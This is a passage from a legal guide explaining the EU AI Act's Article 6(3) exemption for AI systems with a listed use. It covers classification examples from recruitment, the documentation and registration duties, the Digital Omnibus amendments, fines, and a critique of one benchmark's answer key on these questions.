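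The third version ranks the candidates for each vacancy, and it is high-risk for two reasons. First, none of the grounds for exemption applies, because a ranking influences who gets the job. The Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system is a tool that produces scores or a "top 5" list, even though recruiters can override it. Second, the ranking is profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate how suitable people are. The exemption would therefore be unavailable even if one of the grounds did apply.

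In the fourth version, the software reformats CVs and removes duplicates only to prepare them for the ranking model. The code may be identical to that of the first version, but here it is part of a high-risk system. The software fails the test in paragraph 76 because its output feeds the ranking. If it drops a line about a qualification, for example, the model may rank the candidate lower, and the recruiter may never find out why.

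The employment chapter has no example of exactly this arrangement, but its treatment of job descriptions is consistent with it. A system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen can be exempt. If it can also evaluate CVs against the description and recommend candidates, the Commission classifies it as high-risk.

The provider could instead have the ranking model read the original files and send the reformatted copies only to recruiters. The reformatting would then not feed the ranking and might stay exempt as a separable function. The provider could also sell the reformatting tool on its own, as in the first version, to employers who evaluate the CVs themselves.

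### When a flat "no" is wrong

Someone who learns that a listed use does not always make a system high-risk may then wrongly treat the exemption as automatic. The answer key in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) contains this error. The benchmark tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act, five built specifically for such questions and three off-the-shelf. Each assistant answered every question in two modes, one of which added a longer conversation and a challenge from the user. A language model then marked each answer three times against the benchmark's criteria, giving 48 judgments per criterion.

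One benchmark question was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. Answers had to give a clear no, and the answer key expressly listed "not necessarily" as a failure. Answers failed this criterion in 45 of 48 judgments, the most failures in the benchmark. One rejected answer, from the assistant with the best overall score, began with "Not necessarily". On a similar question about systems that detect decision-making patterns, answers failed in 43 of 48 judgments.

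The better answer to both questions is "not necessarily", because the questions leave out facts that decide the classification. The first and fourth versions of the recruitment product both remove duplicates, but only the first can be exempt. An audit of anonymised hiring decisions and the tool that profiles recruiters both detect patterns, but the tool cannot be exempt because it profiles people. Ground (c) also depends on proper human review, which the question about patterns does not mention.

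As a general rule, the key's "no" would mislead the provider of the fourth version into selling a high-risk system without meeting the requirements. It is a reasonable first answer if the system in the question only does structuring and deduplication, as a reader might assume, because both are among recital 53's examples.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that these failures "may partly reflect the annotator's preference", because the key is based on the assumption that users want an unambiguous answer. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgments in a sample, but this only confirms that the model correctly applied the criteria, which it was instructed never to question.

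The benchmark reflects the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Commission published its draft, so the answer key could not reflect the draft's paragraphs on combined systems. But the profiling rule has been in the Act since 2024, and it appears in the benchmark's own materials. In the harder mode, the conversation before each question includes a sample answer explaining that some Annex III systems can avoid high-risk status, but not if they profile people.

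The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a trade group for small developers, suggested another way to summarize the rule in its response to the Commission's consultation in June 2026. It wants the guidelines to say that a listing in Annex III creates a "rebuttable presumption" that a system is high-risk. This is more accurate than a plain yes or no, because it leaves the provider to show that the exemption applies. It would still need a qualification for profiling, because a provider cannot rebut the presumption if its system has a listed use and profiles people.

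## What the provider of an exempt system must still do

A provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt under Article 6(3), and does not need an authority's approval to release it. The provider must conclude that one of the four grounds applies and that the system does not profile people. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document this assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and to give the record to a national authority on request. Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database.

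These duties apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III, so a company that sells software for forecasting desk space does not have to document or register it.

### The record of the assessment

The Act does not prescribe a form for the record. In paragraph 115 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission expects it to describe:

- the system's intended purpose
- the listed use that would otherwise make it high-risk
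- the ground or grounds for exemption, and why they apply
- why the system does not profile people.

A provider whose product only puts CVs into a uniform layout and removes exact duplicates could keep a short record. The provider would name recruitment and selection as the listed use, rely on the ground for narrow procedural tasks, and explain that the software reads personal data without evaluating any applicant. The provider should also record whether the software feeds a larger system, a fact the Commission's list omits, because the same code is high-risk when it prepares CVs for a ranking model.

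Providers of high-risk systems must keep their documentation for ten years. Article 6(4) sets no period for keeping the record of an exempt system, but the Commission wants it available whenever a market surveillance authority asks, so the provider should keep it at least as long as the system is on the market.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights may also obtain the record. Under Article 77, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, they can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation created under the Act if they need it for their work. The authority must then request it from the provider where necessary. For example, an equality body that suspects discrimination in hiring could obtain the assessment of a recruitment tool this way.

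### Duties that fall away and rules that remain

The provider of an exempt system does not have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It needs no conformity assessment or CE marking, and the Act does not require it to monitor the system after release or report serious incidents. Deployers do not have the high-risk duties either. Article 26 does not require an employer to assign trained staff to oversee an exempt tool or to tell workers' representatives about it, though national employment law may require the employer to tell them.

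People affected by an exempt system also lose the right to demand an explanation under Article 86, which applies when a deployer bases a decision with significant effects on the output of a high-risk system. They have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Exempt status does not change how the GDPR or the AI Act's prohibitions apply. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, although the Digital Omnibus softened this duty. The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases.

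The transparency rules in Article 50 apply according to what a system does, whatever its risk class. For example, if an exempt chatbot collects certificates from job applicants and files them by type, its provider must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video may also have to mark the output as artificial. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

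An exempt provider can still have duties under Article 25 if customers adapt or build on its product. If an employer turns a CV formatter into a ranking tool and so becomes its provider, the original provider must supply information, including known limitations, and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and assistance it will give, unless it offers the component publicly under a free and open-source licence. The Digital Omnibus added breaches of these duties to the infringements that can lead to a fine.

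### The dispute over registration

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* compares with the original Act, would have removed the duty to register exempt systems but kept the documented assessment. The Commission considered registration disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. In its questions and answers on the proposal, it said the change would reduce the burden for systems used in high-risk areas for "tasks that are not considered high-risk".

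Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, also objected. They argued that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

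Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* that their provisional deal of May 2026 restored the duty to register. The final Digital Omnibus keeps the entry but shortens it. Its Recital 22 calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but accepts that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

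The Digital Omnibus therefore kept the registration requirement for exempt systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), which the law firm published on 27 July, correctly says that providers must still register and document their assessment, but submit less information to the register. Articles from before the deal are still online, and they describe the proposal, which would have abolished registration. Taylor Wessing, for example, wrote that providers "will no longer be required to register" such systems.

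### What the register will show

Section B of Annex VIII lists the information a provider must submit for an exempt system. The Digital Omnibus deleted two of its original nine points. Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the Member States where the system was on the market or in use. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch reproduces the original annex in *Annex II*, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page has the amended version.

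Entries in the EU database are public for most Annex III areas. If a biometric, law enforcement or migration system is used for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, Article 49(4) requires a shorter entry in a restricted section.

| Information about an exempt system | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it (points 1–3) | Yes | Yes |
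| Trade name and identifying reference (point 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose (point 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Ground for exemption (point 6) | Yes | No |
| Summary of the reasons (point 7) | Deleted | Never required |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled (point 8) | Yes | Yes |
| Member States concerned (point 9) | Deleted | Deleted |

According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the restricted section. The national authorities are the market surveillance authorities for the areas concerned, often the data protection authorities. The entry will not show them which ground the provider relied on, so they will have to request the record to find out. Article 49(4) still refers to point 9, which no longer exists. Although it refers to "high-risk" systems, it must also cover exempt ones, because it specifies which points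 of Section B their entries contain.

The registration rules are less clear for critical infrastructure. High-risk systems in that area go into national registers under Article 49(5), but Article 49(2), which covers exempt systems, makes no exception for critical infrastructure. Read literally, it requires the provider of an exempt waterworks system to register it in the EU database, even though a high-risk one would go into a national register. Under the Commission's guidance for the register, safety components in this area go into national databases, but the guidance does not mention exempt systems. The provider should ask its national authority before registering.

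The first answer in that guidance, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a prototype of the database, says that "only high-risk systems" listed in Annex III need to register, but a later answer correctly states that the duty also applies to systems exempt under Article 6(3). The provider first has to prove its identity and register as a company, then fill in one online form per system. For an exempt system, Section B does not require the declaration of conformity or the instructions for use that a high-risk system needs.

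The database will not show who uses an exempt system. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, but they do not have to register their use of exempt ones. Without point 9, a resident of Portugal who finds an exempt benefits tool in the database also cannot tell from its entry whether the tool is available in Portugal.

### When registration starts

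The Digital Omnibus left the start date for registration unclear. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III. Article 6, which contains the exemption and the duty to document it, is in Section 1. The registration duty is in Article 49, which belongs to Section 5. The postponement does not mention that section, so on a literal reading registration still starts on the general date of 2 August 2026.

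The mismatch drew attention before that date. Henning (2026) wrote in the Euractiv article *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that it could mean companies still had to register by 2 August. Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, says the duty "formally remains applicable" from that day. Both discuss high-risk systems, but the same problem applies to exempt systems.

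Article 49(2) probably has no practical effect until Article 6(3) applies. Article 49(2) covers a system that its provider "has concluded" is not high-risk under Article 6(3), and a provider can hardly reach that conclusion under a provision that does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI Act Service Desk indirectly support this view. They give 2 December 2027 as the start date for the obligations on high-risk systems in Annex III, including registration, but give no date for exempt systems.

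An authority would also struggle to justify penalising a provider for not registering a system before the database exists, and Henning reported that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. Providers should plan to register exempt systems that they release from 2 December 2027. A cautious provider would have the information ready earlier, in case the database opens before then.

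Providers probably do not need to register systems already on the market by that date, since Article 49(2) requires registration before release. Requiring registration for these systems would also be odd, because an exempt system would have to be registered while a high-risk system of the same age could stay outside the rules until its design changed significantly.

### Checks and fines

After an exempt system is released, a market surveillance authority must evaluate its classification under Article 80 if the authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the authority finds that it is, it orders the provider to meet the requirements and take corrective action within a set period. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. Article 80 has applied since August 2026, but authorities have little to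 enforce under it until the high-risk rules start to apply.

The provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Article 80 refers to Article 99 for the amount but doesn't specify which of its ceilings applies. The most likely is the one in Article 99(4) for breaches of high-risk providers' obligations, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling of €35 million or 7% is for prohibited practices. A provider that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

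For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts applies. A firm with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000 under Article 99(4). The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

A provider that makes an honest mistake does not face the specific fine for evasion, but its system was high-risk all along, so it may have breached the high-risk obligations in the meantime. Article 99(7) treats negligence as one factor in setting a fine. A careful record made before release would be the provider's best evidence of good faith. An authority trying to prove evasion could point to a record that ignores an obvious problem, such as a ranking function the provider advertises on its website.

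Failing to register an exempt system is a separate breach. Article 99(4) does not list it, so national penalty rules normally determine the consequences. But for systems that the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises itself, the Digital Omnibus allows the Office to fine any infringement, "including those not listed" in Article 99(4), up to the ceiling in that paragraph. With some exceptions, these systems include those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those integrated into very large online platforms. A large AI company that sold an exempt CV formatter built on its own model without registering it could therefore face a much higher fine than a competitor under national supervision.

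### Is self-assessment a loophole?

One objection to self-assessment is that providers decide whether their own systems are exempt, and they have a financial incentive to say yes because high-risk status is expensive and an exemption costs little. Nobody checks the decision before release. Without a register, an authority would have to discover that a system existed before it could ask the provider for its record of the decision, which is why critics saw the Commission's proposal as a loophole.

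However, most providers of high-risk systems in Annex III also assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems can currently require an outside body to assess conformity, as recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus confirms. It would be hard to justify prior approval for a system that removes duplicate CVs when the provider of one that ranks job applicants can check its own compliance. The high-risk provider must produce far more evidence, though, and a provider that falsely claims the exemption avoids that work.

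Proportionality is a weaker argument against registration than against prior approval. A provider that has documented its assessment already has the information for the form, and the Commission's proposal would still have required the assessment. In its questions and answers, the Commission promised lower compliance costs overall but gave no figure for registration. Registration could still become a burden for a company with dozens of small tools, because each needs its own entry.

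The Commission's questions and answers also give no estimate of how many systems will use the exemption. They mention an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, but it dates from the preparation of the Act, and the Commission's 2021 proposal did not yet contain the exemption, so the figure cannot show how many systems Article 6(3) will exempt. The database may eventually provide a count, at least of the providers who register.

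Deleting the summary of reasons was the more doubtful part of the compromise. It saved providers a few sentences they had already written, and it makes the public register less useful for checking their claims. Suppose a provider registers a tool that summarises benefit claims and relies on the exemption for preparatory tasks. A welfare organisation can see from the entry that the classification is open to question, but not how the provider justified it. It can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the authority can request the full record. The deletion makes no difference for police and migration systems, because their restricted entries never had to include the summary.

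Registration also does not help authorities find a provider who wrongly claims that its system has no listed use. Under that claim, the provider does not have to write a record under Article 6(4) or register the system, so an authority would have to learn about the system from a complaint, a customer or its own inspections.
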